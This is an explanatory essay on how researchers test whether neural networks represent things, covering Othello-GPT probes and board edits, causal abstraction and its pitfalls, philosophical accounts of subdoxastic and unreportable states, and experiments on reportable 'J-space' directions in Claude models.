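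Changing a state can easily change the output by accident in a transformer, which usually rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it. In a simplified version, the network divides the vector by its length. The vector (3, 4, 0) has length 5, so the next layer receives (0.6, 0.8, 0). If an edit adds 12 in the third dimension, and no later neuron reads that dimension, the length still rises to 13 and the next layer receives (0.23, 0.31, 0.92). The first two numbers have shrunk by more than half, so the output may well change, even though the network doesn't otherwise use the edited dimension. A sensible control is to make an edit of the same size in a random direction. If it has much the same effect, the chosen direction isn't special.

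A scale could still represent something. If a network's scores were large on familiar questions and small on unfamiliar ones, and later processing relied on the difference, the scale might stand for familiarity. The bias and the accidental rescaling aren't representations because they don't correlate with anything the rest of the network relies on.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known attempt to show more than mere influence uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. So the legal moves depend on which squares are full and the colour of each disc, which may change many times during a game.

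In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves such as "F5 D6 C3". Its vocabulary was the 60 squares that are empty when a game begins. It received no rules and no picture of the board, and its weights started at random, so it began with no information about which squares were neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice on new games was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training.

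The network had not simply memorised the games. The researchers trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, yet the copy's error rate on the full range of games was only 0.02 percent.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 percent of the time, not much better than they did on an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer was wrong only 1.7 percent of the time at the best layer, but more than 25 percent of the time on the untrained network.

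Goldstein and Levinstein explain why this leaves the question open. The activations might contain only a record of the moves, and a powerful probe could work out the board from that record using rules learned in its own training. The comparison with the untrained network makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since training the network may have made the moves easier to read. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same caution about this probe.

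So Li and colleagues edited the board that the probe had found. They would pick a white disc, for instance, and adjust the activations *x* in small steps until the probe read it as black:

*x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*

Here *L* measures how far the probe's reading is from the board they wanted, ∂*L*/∂*x* is the direction in which *L* rises fastest, and α sets the step size. They had to repeat the edit in several layers. In one example, they edited a single layer and the next layer turned the disc back to its original colour, presumably because it still had access to earlier activations that they hadn't changed.

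If the edited board has *N* legal moves, the network's top *N* choices should be those moves. Li and colleagues counted each illegal move among the choices and each legal move missing from them as an error. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the edited board, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

The impossible boards are the best evidence against the idea that the internal state is only a record of moves. No legal game leads to them, so the edit can't have worked by replacing one legal game with another. The edits also had specific effects. When the researchers changed one square at a time, the squares that affected a predicted move were almost always the ones that made it legal.

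### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly, because linear probes did so badly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. The network tracks whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it is black or white.

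A disc is black if it is "mine" (it belongs to the player about to move) and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. Working out its colour is therefore like working out whether two neurons match, which no linear probe can do from the two neurons alone. A linear probe was right up to 99.6 percent of the time with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with 75 percent with colour labels.

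Editing the board also became much simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" to the residual stream in every layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They could also erase a disc by adding the direction for "empty", which reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

The finding corrects the content attributed to the network's states, which probe accuracy alone might never have done. The larger probe identified the colours almost perfectly because it could combine "mine" with whose turn it was. Anyone relying on its accuracy would have concluded that the network represents black and white discs.

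Later studies found similar encodings of the Othello board in other networks. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" succeeds even on a single-layer network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen, and concluded that all of them learned the board's layout.

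### How much of the play depends on the board?

Nanda and colleagues found that, late in the game, OthelloGPT often finds the legal moves before it has computed the complete board. This reverses the usual account, which *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises, on which the network first updates its board and then uses it to find the legal moves. From about the 30th move, Nanda and colleagues could sometimes read the correct legal moves from an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common as the board filled up. They suggest that simpler rules, which don't need the whole board, may be enough by then, and note that any given empty square is more likely to be a legal move as the game goes on.

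Yet editing the board late in the game still worked, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network probably has more than one route to its answer. A successful edit shows that changing the board is enough to change the moves, but not that the network normally needs the board to find them. In their later paper on world models, Li and colleagues accept that Othello-GPT also uses brittle rules of thumb, so its board explains only part of what it does.

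*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) raises a different doubt by testing how networks extrapolate from a little information about a new task. Networks that had learned Othello tended to extrapolate according to which moves were legal next, not according to the board itself. Two quite different boards can have the same legal moves, so such a network might treat them alike when learning something new. This is compatible with the edits, since the network may compute the whole board and still generalise by the few facts that matter for the next move. But it counts against saying the network has a general-purpose picture of the game.

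It is also unclear how closely the probe's directions match the ones the network uses. *MetaOthello* (2026) studies transformers that learn several variants of the game at once. Board edits in one variant were about as accurate with a probe trained on the classic game as with that variant's own probe, even where the two probes' directions were only moderately similar. A successful edit therefore shows that a direction is close enough to the network's own to have the right effect, but the two may not match exactly.

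### States that carry a task

Each direction in Othello-GPT concerns a particular square, but some states in language models seem to carry a task. If a prompt lists the pairs "hot, cold", "tall, short" and "early, late" and then gives the word "wet", a language model will usually continue with "dry". In 2024, Eric Todd and colleagues showed that they could transfer such a task to a prompt with no examples. They averaged the outputs of certain attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) over many such lists and summed the averages. When they added the resulting *function vector* to the activations on a new prompt, the model tended to give the opposite of the word in that prompt.

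A function vector for opposites helps to produce "dry" after "wet" and "slow" after "fast", whereas the lens direction for "spider" simply pushes the model towards one word. The function vector resembles whatever Ach's instructions left in his subjects, and it does well on Ward's test for directive states because the behaviour it produces varies with the input.

Even so, a function vector might only select a mechanism, as railway points send a train down one track without representing its destination. Whether it also represents the task depends on how the vector arises. When a prompt lists example pairs, the model's state depends on what the pairs have in common. If the pairs were opposites but the model went into the state it normally has for synonyms, we could reasonably say that it had mistaken the task. When a researcher inserts the vector into a prompt without examples, the vector can't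 be right or wrong about anything there unless it keeps the meaning it had in the prompts it came from.

### Harding's three tests

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has turned these considerations into three tests, which Geiger and colleagues, of whom she is one, apply to neural networks. Relative to some task, a state represents a property only if

- it carries information about the property,
- the system uses that information to perform the task, and
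- the state could misrepresent the property.

Probes address the first test, and interventions address the second. The neuron that stays at 5 fails the first test, and the idle neuron in the two-neuron network fails the second.

Geiger and colleagues' main example is the *hierarchical equality* task, which psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of things, such as two shapes and two faces, and judges whether the pairs show the same relation. When the two shapes differ, the answer is yes if the faces also differ and no if the faces match.

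An obvious algorithm is to compare the shapes, compare the faces, and then compare the two results. The circuit of four switches and a lamp does this, with *B*₁ for the shapes and *B*₂ for the faces. To find out if a network does too, we need to test whether some part of it behaves as *B*₂ does, including when someone interferes with that part.

Geiger and colleagues' hand-built network codes each shape and each face as a number. Call the numbers *x*₁ to *x*₄. The first hidden layer has four neurons:

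*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

*h*₃ = ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄), *h*₄ = ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃)

When the inputs are 0 or 1, *p* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ is 0 if the shapes are the same and 1 if they differ, and *q* = *h*₃ + *h*₄ does the same for the faces. The remaining layers then compute

ReLU(|*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*))

and an output of 0 means yes. If both pairs match, the result is 0. If neither does, it is ReLU(0 − 1.98), which is also 0. If only one pair matches, it is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means no.

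In an interchange intervention, we might start with a base input that has different shapes and two smiling faces. Here *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, so the network answers no. We then run the network on a source input with one smiling and one frowning face, and copy its values of *h*₃ and *h*₄ into the run on the base input. Now *q* is 1 and the network answers yes. The algorithm also answers yes if we set *B*₂ to "different" and leave *B*₁ alone. The network and the algorithm give the same answer for all 256 combinations of base and source from the 16 possible inputs.

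When every such exchange in the network has the same effect as the matching exchange in the algorithm, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. It leaves out details, such as whether *h*₃ or *h*₄ is the active neuron, but predicts the result of each exchange. For networks that fit less well, researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the percentage of exchanges for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

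Together, *h*₃ and *h*₄ pass Harding's first two tests for the property of having the same expression. Intervention also suggests how they could fail. If someone activates *h*₃ when both faces are smiling, the rest of the network proceeds as if the faces differed and gives the wrong answer.

### Errors that no researcher made

Errors that arise by themselves are harder to identify. Suppose a trained network fits the algorithm except for one pair of different faces, which puts it into the state it normally has for matching faces. It seems natural to say that the network has misrepresented this pair. But a slightly odder algorithm, whose *B*₂ means "the same, or that particular pair", fits the network perfectly, and on that description the network made no mistake.

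This is Fodor's problem about dogs and badly lit horses. Interventions can't solve it, because the odd algorithm predicts the network's behaviour at least as well as the simpler one under every exchange tested. Geiger and colleagues give two reasons for sometimes preferring the simpler algorithm. It may be a better guide to new cases, and if the wider system tends to correct the answer as an error, the simpler algorithm describes what the network is moving towards. Misrepresentation then depends partly on facts about learning or function outside the experiment.

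### An edit can open an idle route

In networks trained on the equality task, Geiger and colleagues could not find separate groups of neurons for *B*₁ and *B*₂. They first had to rotate the activation space so that each variable corresponded to a set of directions instead of a set of neurons. They found the rotation with *distributed alignment search*, which optimizes it so that the network's answers after each exchange match the algorithm's as often as possible. Because this method selects edits for their effect on the answers, it may find edits that create the match instead of revealing variables the network already uses.

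Consider a network with three hidden neurons whose activity on an input *x* is (*x*, 0, *x*), and whose output is

0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃ = *x*

The output comes entirely from *h*₃. It does not depend on *h*₁, and *h*₂ is 0 for every input, although changing *h*₂ would change the output. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. We replace the part of the base activation that lies along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which mixes *h*₁ with *h*₂, with the same part of the source activation. The base activation (1, 0, 1) extends 0.71 along this direction and the source activation (5, 0, 5) extends 3.54, so the replacement adds 2.83 times the direction, or (2, 2, 0). The new activation is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

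The edit moved information from a neuron that doesn't affect the output into one that is normally inactive. The resulting output exactly matches the output for the source input, which misleadingly suggests that the direction carries the value the network uses. Ablation is also misleading, because removing the part of (1, 0, 1) along the direction leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1) and reduces the output to 0.

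Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described this *subspace illusion* in 2024. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the definition of the illusion also rules out explanations that seem good, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov's group had trained and evaluated their edits. Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers, so the disagreement is more about how to define and avoid the problem than about whether such edits are possible.

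In the example, testing each part separately shows which one changes the output. Exchanging *h*₁ alone has no effect because nothing reads it, and exchanging *h*₂ alone has no effect because it is 0 on both inputs. Exchanging *h*₃ alone changes the output to 5. Researchers can't test every way of dividing a direction into parts in a network with thousands of dimensions, but they can check whether the network itself writes to the direction they are editing.

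Nanda and colleagues found that when a player has used a square in Othello-GPT, attention heads in the first layer pass that information to later positions. The vector they write points almost opposite to the probe's direction for "empty", with an average cosine of −0.86, where −1 would be exactly opposite. So the network uses a direction close to the probe's even when no experimenter intervenes.

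### When any network fits any algorithm

A rotation is a linear map from activations to the variables of an algorithm. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear, and some networks do seem to use non-linear codes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without this restriction. In its version of an exchange, a reversible map φ turns the activations into new variables, the researcher replaces some of these with values from another input, and the reverse map φ⁻¹ turns the result back into activations.

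They prove that some such map will fit any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it, given a few further assumptions. The main ones are that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, that every layer has activations leading to each possible output, and that the algorithm's steps can fit into the order of the network's layers.

The explanation is roughly that, if every input has its own activations, the map φ can label each activation with the values the algorithm would compute for that input. After an exchange, the labels may form a combination that no real input has. The network's normal behaviour doesn't determine which activation such a combination should become, so φ⁻¹ can map it to one that produces the answer the algorithm requires. The map then carries out the algorithm itself, just as a large probe may compute the property it is supposed to find.

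Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of this kind. One task was to supply the right name after text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The researchers fitted it to language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two largest learned the task, but with a sufficiently flexible map, the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size perfectly. An untrained network on the equality task reached over 80 percent.

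A model with random weights can get a perfect interchange score even though it has not learned to track who gave the mango to whom. So a perfect score can be worthless as evidence of what a network represents, even when the experiments changed both activations and outputs.

Linear maps gave more believable results. For the largest model, they came close to a perfect fit only after full training, and their score rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues admit that this makes linear codes look like the right assumption, but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may be helping to solve it. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss states that the network uses, but allowing any map will lead them to find states that aren't there.

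One of the paper's experiments suggests a way to tell the difference. When the researchers trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, it fit poorly. A map that captured how the model tracks givers and receivers should have worked for any names.

Geiger and colleagues base their reply mainly on generalisation. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements any algorithm that can be mapped onto it, but they argue that not every such claim is explanatory. If a child solves the equality task by comparing the pairs, we expect the child to cope when arrows pointing up and down replace the faces. If the child fails, we conclude that the state we found represented at best sameness of expression, not sameness in general. They cite a study of language models in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how the models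 would do on new versions of a task, such as one with a price in a different currency.

### What strong evidence would look like

Each of these failures suggests a result that would rule it out.

| Result | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Exchanging the state between ordinary inputs changes the output | A constant, such as a bias |
| The output changes in the particular way the content predicts, and random edits of the same size don't do this | A change of scale or general damage |
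| The network itself writes to the edited direction, and the parts of the edit work separately | An idle route |
| A simple map fits the trained network but not an untrained one, and still works on new kinds of input | A map that does the work itself |
| When the state is wrong without any edit, the output is wrong in the matching way | A content that could never be mistaken |
| Removing the state damages performance | A spare state that the network could do without |

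No single row is enough. A state that met all six conditions would be very hard to describe as a mere cause, because its supposed content would have let us predict what it responds to, what it does, and how it goes wrong.

Othello-GPT's inner board meets several of these conditions. The map is linear, and edits change the network's predicted moves in the way the rules require, even on boards that no legal game could produce. There is also evidence that the network itself writes to the "empty" directions. The evidence on removal is weaker, because late in the game the network seems able to predict many moves without a complete board. It would be useful to know whether the network's rare illegal moves follow from mistakes in its inner board. If the inner board marked a disc as "yours" when it was really "mine", and the network then made an illegal move that would have been legal on that mistaken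 board, this would show misrepresentation without any edit by a researcher.

The legality of a move in Othello depends on the discs along whole lines, so the states for many squares have to work together in a way that matches the layout of the board. This makes them more like the groove that guides a car round a bend than like a firing pin, although Ramsey could dismiss a single square's state as a relay, since it responds to moves and affects later moves. The edits change the board position to which the network applies the rules, but no edit in these experiments changed a state whose content was that a move must trap an opponent's disc. As far as this evidence goes, Othello-GPT represents the board and has the rules only as tacit information. It can't report either, because its vocabulary consists only of the names of 60 squares.

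## Must a representation be open to report?

Like Othello-GPT, people rely on states that they can't describe, even though they have far more words. Such states can pass the main tests for representation. The states people can describe do seem different, though, and experiments on language models now give some idea of how.

### States that lead to beliefs

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, used *subdoxastic* for psychological states that help to produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. One of his examples comes from Bela Julesz, who showed people two copies of a random pattern of black and white dots, one to each eye. If the copies were identical, the pattern looked flat. If he shifted part of one copy sideways, that part appeared in front of the rest or behind it. People could say that it looked nearer or further away, but not why. The dots gave no other clue to depth,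 so some state in the visual system must have registered the shift.

Stich thought that such states differ from beliefs partly because people have no access to them. People ordinarily agree with a statement of something they believe when asked, but they don't agree in this way with a statement of a rule of their grammar. Access doesn't settle every case, though. E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a young woman, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in that one but generally couldn't say what differed. Some of them might have noticed the pupils if asked about them, but Stich thought it more natural to describe the question as giving them a new belief than as reminding them of an old one.

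He explained this by a further difference, which he called inferential isolation. A person can use almost any belief as a premise for almost any conclusion, given suitable other beliefs. Suppose a linguist believes that if English has a certain rule, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she comes to believe that English has the rule, she will probably conclude that he is. But if her brain merely uses the rule to understand sentences, she won't draw this conclusion.

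A few years later, the philosopher Gareth Evans made a similar point about a rat that avoids a food which once made it ill. A person who believes the food is poisonous might also avoid it, but might instead feed it to an enemy or take small doses to build up immunity. The rat's state leads only to avoidance. Stout's chick seems to be in the same position, since its state *S* only stops the peck.

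A state might be open to report without being widely used in inference. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, a post on The Brains Blog with the same title as Stich's paper, describes a hypothetical person who is disposed to judge consciously that a principle of syntax holds, but not to infer anything about Chomsky from it. Experiments can test whether reportability and wide use go together in a real system.

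Stich denied that subdoxastic states are beliefs but still described them as representing things. On his account, saying that a state represents some fact means that it resembles the belief in that fact in some interesting way. It may resemble the belief in what normally causes it, in what follows from it or in its other effects. The state in Julesz's experiment has some of the causes that a belief about the shifted dots would have, and it leads to a similar judgement about depth. Being reportable is only one way of resembling a belief, so a state can represent something without being reportable.

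Stich said that how much resemblance is required depends on the investigator's purposes. This makes content depend partly on the investigator's interests, much as Egan thinks it does. Stich's account also explains other representations by comparing them with beliefs, which leaves the content of beliefs unexplained. But the case for subdoxastic representations doesn't depend on his account. If the visual system has the function of measuring the shift between the two eyes' images, its measurement can be wrong whether or not anyone can describe it.

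The philosopher Gilbert Harman went further and treated even the stimulation of the retina as a belief, because he held that perception is a kind of inference and that we infer only from what we believe. Stich accepted that even the earliest stages of perception may involve inference, but he preferred to give up the principle that only beliefs can take part in inference.

### Seeing without saying so

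People with blindsight say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can guess where something is in that part better than chance. Dienes and Perner (1998), in *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, point out that the results depended on how researchers asked. A 1974 study got a more convincing performance than a 1973 study because the researchers told the patient that there would be a light the patient could not see, and to guess where it was and point to it anyway.

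The state that guides the pointing hand carries information about the light and can be wrong about where the light is. It therefore passes the usual tests for representation, except perhaps the strict one that requires the system to be able to discover its own mistakes. It lacks something close to what the philosopher Ned Block calls *access consciousness*, the availability of information for reasoning and for the direct control of action and speech. Block distinguishes this from *phenomenal consciousness*, the subjective feel of an experience. A blindsighted person's report is mainly evidence about access. Whether an experience could occur without access is also disputed, but a state could represent the light either way.

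Dienes and Perner propose an account of what an unreportable state lacks. Suppose someone knows that the animal in front of her is a cat. Her knowledge involves a property (being a cat), an individual (this animal), the attribution of the property to the individual, and the fact that this is true now rather than part of a story. They call any of these aspects explicit if she has an internal state whose function is to indicate it. An aspect without such a state may still be implicit in how she uses the others.

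These aspects build on one another. A state can specify only the property of being a cat, but it must specify both the animal and the property to mark it as a fact that this animal is a cat. Knowing that one knows this adds two more aspects, the attitude of knowing and the self who has it, and these require all the others.

Dienes and Perner apply this to words flashed too briefly for people to notice. Someone shown "butter" this way is more likely to include it when asked to list milk products, but doesn't say "butter" when asked which word appeared. Dienes and Perner suggest that the flash produced a state for the word but no state for the event of its appearing. Listing milk products requires only the word, but the question about which word appeared is about the event. Telling people to guess helps them name the word because it lets them say whatever comes to mind first.

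In similar experiments, people recognised "nurse" as a word more quickly after the word "doctor" was flashed without their noticing it. Pillsbury had found that a spoken word affects how people read a related one, but his subjects heard the first word clearly. Because people did not notice the flashed word, they could not have consciously used it as a clue.

According to Dienes and Perner, people can report something verbally only if they have explicitly attributed a property to an individual and marked this as a fact. Their first reason is that a sentence normally picks something out and then says something about it. Their second is that people can't take everything they hear at face value, so they need to distinguish what is true from what someone has merely said. The second reason seems stronger for listeners than for speakers. A child who calls out "cat" on seeing one has told us something,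 even if the child can't mark what is fact and what is fiction.

On this theory, an unreportable state may still have content, but less content than a report would need. A state for "butter" can be mistaken if the word on the screen was "batter", but it isn't a belief that the word "butter" appeared a moment ago.

### A correct sum with the wrong explanation

Claude 3.5 Haiku's report of how it added 36 and 59 failed in a different way. The model used two paths, one to estimate the sum and the other to find its last digit. If the estimate is somewhere from 91 to 99 and the last digit is 5, the answer can only be 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described carrying the 1, as children learn at school, an explanation it presumably learned from people's descriptions of how they add.

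The model could report the result but not the process that led to it, and people have the same difficulty. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare the case with *choice blindness*, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has switched the option they chose, then explain why they chose the one in front of them. Dehaene and Naccache suggest the comparison is promising but say it needs more evidence.

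The false explanation doesn't show that the states on the two paths had no content. If the estimate had been 20 too high, the model would probably have answered 115, and we would naturally explain the error by saying it had overestimated the sum. A report is another output, which a model may produce from quite different states than the ones it describes. A wrong report is therefore evidence about how the model produced the report, and only indirectly about how it did the sum.

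### How the Jacobian lens works

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that the Jacobian lens finds word directions from the effects of small changes to a model's activations. Suppose a researcher slightly changes the residual stream in layer *l* at token position *t*. The change affects the final layer at that position and at later ones. If the change is small enough, doubling it roughly doubles the effect. The Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number in the final layer changes when each number in layer *l* changes slightly.

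The lens for a layer is the average of these matrices:

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)

Here *h* stands for the residual stream, and *t*′ is either *t* or a later position. The researchers averaged over positions and over 1,000 texts similar to those used in training. To read an activation *h* from layer *l*, they skip the remaining layers and compute

softmax(*W* norm(*J*ₗ*h*))

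where "norm" rescales the vector and *W* is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final vector into scores for tokens. The highest scores give a list of words that the activation disposes the model to say. Each row of the matrix *WJ*ₗ is the lens direction for one token.

The averaging matters because a state's effect in a single text mixes what the state generally disposes the model to say with what it happens to be doing there. For example, in a sentence about legs, a small step along some direction might raise the score for "spider" by 1 and the score for "8" by 3. In each of 999 other texts, the same step might raise the score for "spider" by 1 and not change the score for "8". Judging by the sentence about legs alone, the direction would seem to be mainly about the number 8. Over all 1,000 texts, the average increase is 1 for "spider" and 0.003 for "8".

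The J-space consists of the activations we can build by adding positive amounts of a few lens directions. The limit to a few is essential because a language model has more lens directions than dimensions, so without it nearly any activation might count as part of the J-space. With the three directions in a plane described earlier, each at 120° to the others, we can reach every point in the plane if we may use two at a time, but only the points on three lines running out from the centre if we may use one. The researchers usually allow no more than 25 directions. With that limit, the J-space never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variance in a layer's activations beyond what random directions would explain.

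By construction, then, states in the J-space are close to being reportable. It was an open question whether they would do anything else.

### What else the reportable states do

The researchers first checked that the lens directions affect reports. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the lens just before the answer, and when they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby", the model named rugby.

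The researchers then measured concepts without using the lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model answered a request to talk about it, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. Only 6 or 7 percent of the resulting vector's variance lay in the J-space. Swapping only this part of one concept's vector for another's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping only the rest, scaled to the same strength, did so in 5 percent. This is roughly what one would expect, because the lens selects directions for their effect on words.

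The same comparison is more informative for silent reasoning, where the concept's word is never the answer. For an unstated step such as "China", the researchers made a vector from texts that implied China in different ways and contained different questions about it. The J-space part typically explained 10 to 15 percent of the vector's variance. Over 90 prompts, swapping that part changed the final answer as expected in 61 percent of trials, compared with 28 percent for swapping the rest. When they swapped the rest but kept the concept's lens directions at their original values, the rate fell from 28 to 6 percent. So even the part outside the J-space seems to have affected the answer mostly through the J-space.

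Lens directions also take part in planning. Sonnet 4.5 completed the rhyme for "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and "fight" appeared in the lens before the second line began. Replacing it with "light" made the line end in "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the planned ending had been influencing the words leading up to it.

Like people, the model can to some extent keep one thing in mind while doing another. The researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting, and "orange" appeared in the lens as the model wrote "crookedly". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" later. Without such an instruction, these words almost never appeared. Telling the model to ignore something made it appear less often than telling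 the model to think about it, but more often than giving no instruction. People have similar trouble when told not to think of a white bear.

Stich and Evans describe a belief as something that should serve many purposes. To test for this, the researchers swapped the direction for one country with that for another, such as France with China, while the model completed sentences about the country's capital, language and continent. The same swap produced the Chinese answer each time. They repeated the test with months, animals and number words, using 16 kinds of question in all. The expected answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, or 40 percent, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

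The exchange was far from perfect. It worked best where the original concept was strongly present in the lens, as it was for countries, and poorly for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may have working states for numbers that don't line up with the directions for the words "two" and "three". If the second explanation is right, the lens misses some states that are as widely useful as the ones it finds.

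### What continues without them

The difference between reportable and unreportable states matters because the model does not use the J-space for everything. In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations while it read the accompanying question. The model then named French as the language of the passage. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the passage. Results were similar for all eight passages the researchers tried.

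"Spanish" appeared in the lens about as often in every task, so its presence didn't show that the model was using it. The researchers changed the activations only on the question, so the model could have continued the passage in Spanish by using the passage's unaltered words and activations. The experiment shows that continuing the passage doesn't depend on the state that determines the model's report, but it doesn't show which other state the task depends on.

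The line-length experiment fills part of this gap because the researchers made the exchange at every position. The exchange changed the model's answer when they asked how long the line was, but left the line breaks where they were. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the model answered "F" for a number in the forties, and "S" after they exchanged the forties for the sixties. Number words appeared in the lens more often for this question than when the model only had to give the number, even though its answer did not include the number.

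The researchers also removed the J-space more generally. At each position, across a range of layers, they removed the ten most active lens directions, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 could still judge whether a review was favourable, find an answer in a text and do well on multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero in the strongest version of the removal. It also became worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at tasks such as translation, summarising and writing sonnets.

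The model's performance on mathematical problems fell less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. Writing out a step apparently does some of what the J-space otherwise does, by making the result available to later steps.

This division between automatic and flexible tasks is useful, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't yet predict whether a new task will need the J-space. They suggest that one could define a task as automatic for the model if it doesn't need the J-space, but then the claim that automatic tasks proceed without it would be true by definition.

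### Can a model detect a planted thought?

Sonnet 4.5 named lightning after the researchers planted that word's direction in its activations. This may not mean that the model had noticed something odd about its own state, given another result from the same experiment. The prompt said that someone might have planted a thought. When nobody had planted anything and the researchers began the model's answer with a claim to have detected a planted thought, its most likely next word was "elephant". That word had already appeared in the lens while the model was processing the prompt.

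After "lightning" was planted, the model said the word only where its answer had to name the thought. The planted state therefore stayed available until it was needed, rather than simply making the model say "lightning" as soon as possible. But in the elephant case, the model also named a thought when none had been planted, so it will do this at least if its answer already claims that there is one. The experiment is good evidence that the model can report what a planted state is about, but much weaker evidence that it can distinguish a planted state from one of its own.

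The researchers also found how the information might reach the answer. When they switched off the 1 percent of attention heads that were best at copying lens directions from one position to another, the rate at which the model named the planted word fell from 54 to 9 percent. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers didn't reduce it. The dispute over imageless thought stalled partly because nobody could alter the state that a person claimed to be reporting. In a language model, researchers can alter the state and check whether the report changes with it.

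There are also signs that the model keeps track of its own performance. The researchers told it not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying a sentence. It copied the sentence perfectly, but the forbidden thing nearly always appeared in the lens. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93 percent of trials, and "damn" in 82 percent. These words never appeared when the model was told to think about the thing. Before the model was trained as an assistant, the figures were 17 and 30 percent.

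The model may be registering its failure to suppress the thought. But its words might be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure, and the researchers say they haven't ruled this out. Comparing trials in which suppression failed with trials in which it succeeded would help, but with these instructions suppression hardly ever succeeded.

Removing part of the J-space also made the model's descriptions of its own experience more detached and mechanical. The same change occurred when the model described a person's experience of opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The J-space therefore seems to help the model write about experience in general, and the result doesn't show that the model's original descriptions of its own experience were accurate.

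### A workspace like ours?

The researchers compare the J-space with the *global workspace*, a theory of how people become conscious of information. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work in parallel without our awareness. We become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace from which the other processes can read it. Speech is one of these processes, which is why people can report what they are conscious of. So under this theory, being reportable is a sign that information is widely available, not the cause of its availability.

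Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, regard the J-space as a close parallel. Their assessment isn't fully independent, because they exchanged ideas with Anthropic's team while writing their commentary, the team ran new experiments in response, and they say Claude helped with the first draft. Outside confirmation is more limited, since the test of 19 other models mentioned earlier didn't look for a workspace.

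One difference Dehaene and Naccache raised is how information enters the workspace. In people, a faint stimulus at the threshold of awareness either enters or doesn't, and brain activity differs sharply between the two cases. Anthropic's team looked for something similar by mixing the input vectors for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activation changed gradually with the proportions of the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched suddenly between them as the proportions changed. Dehaene and Naccache welcomed this result, but they still regard the limits on what can enter the workspace as an open question.

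The J-space also seems too large compared with human working memory, which is usually estimated to hold three or four items. It can contain about 25 active directions at once, but many of these are for related words that may belong to one idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of them at any point, and only one or two in any single layer.

The theory predicts that the brain has neurons that specialise in the workspace, but the J-space uses the same neurons that carry everything else.

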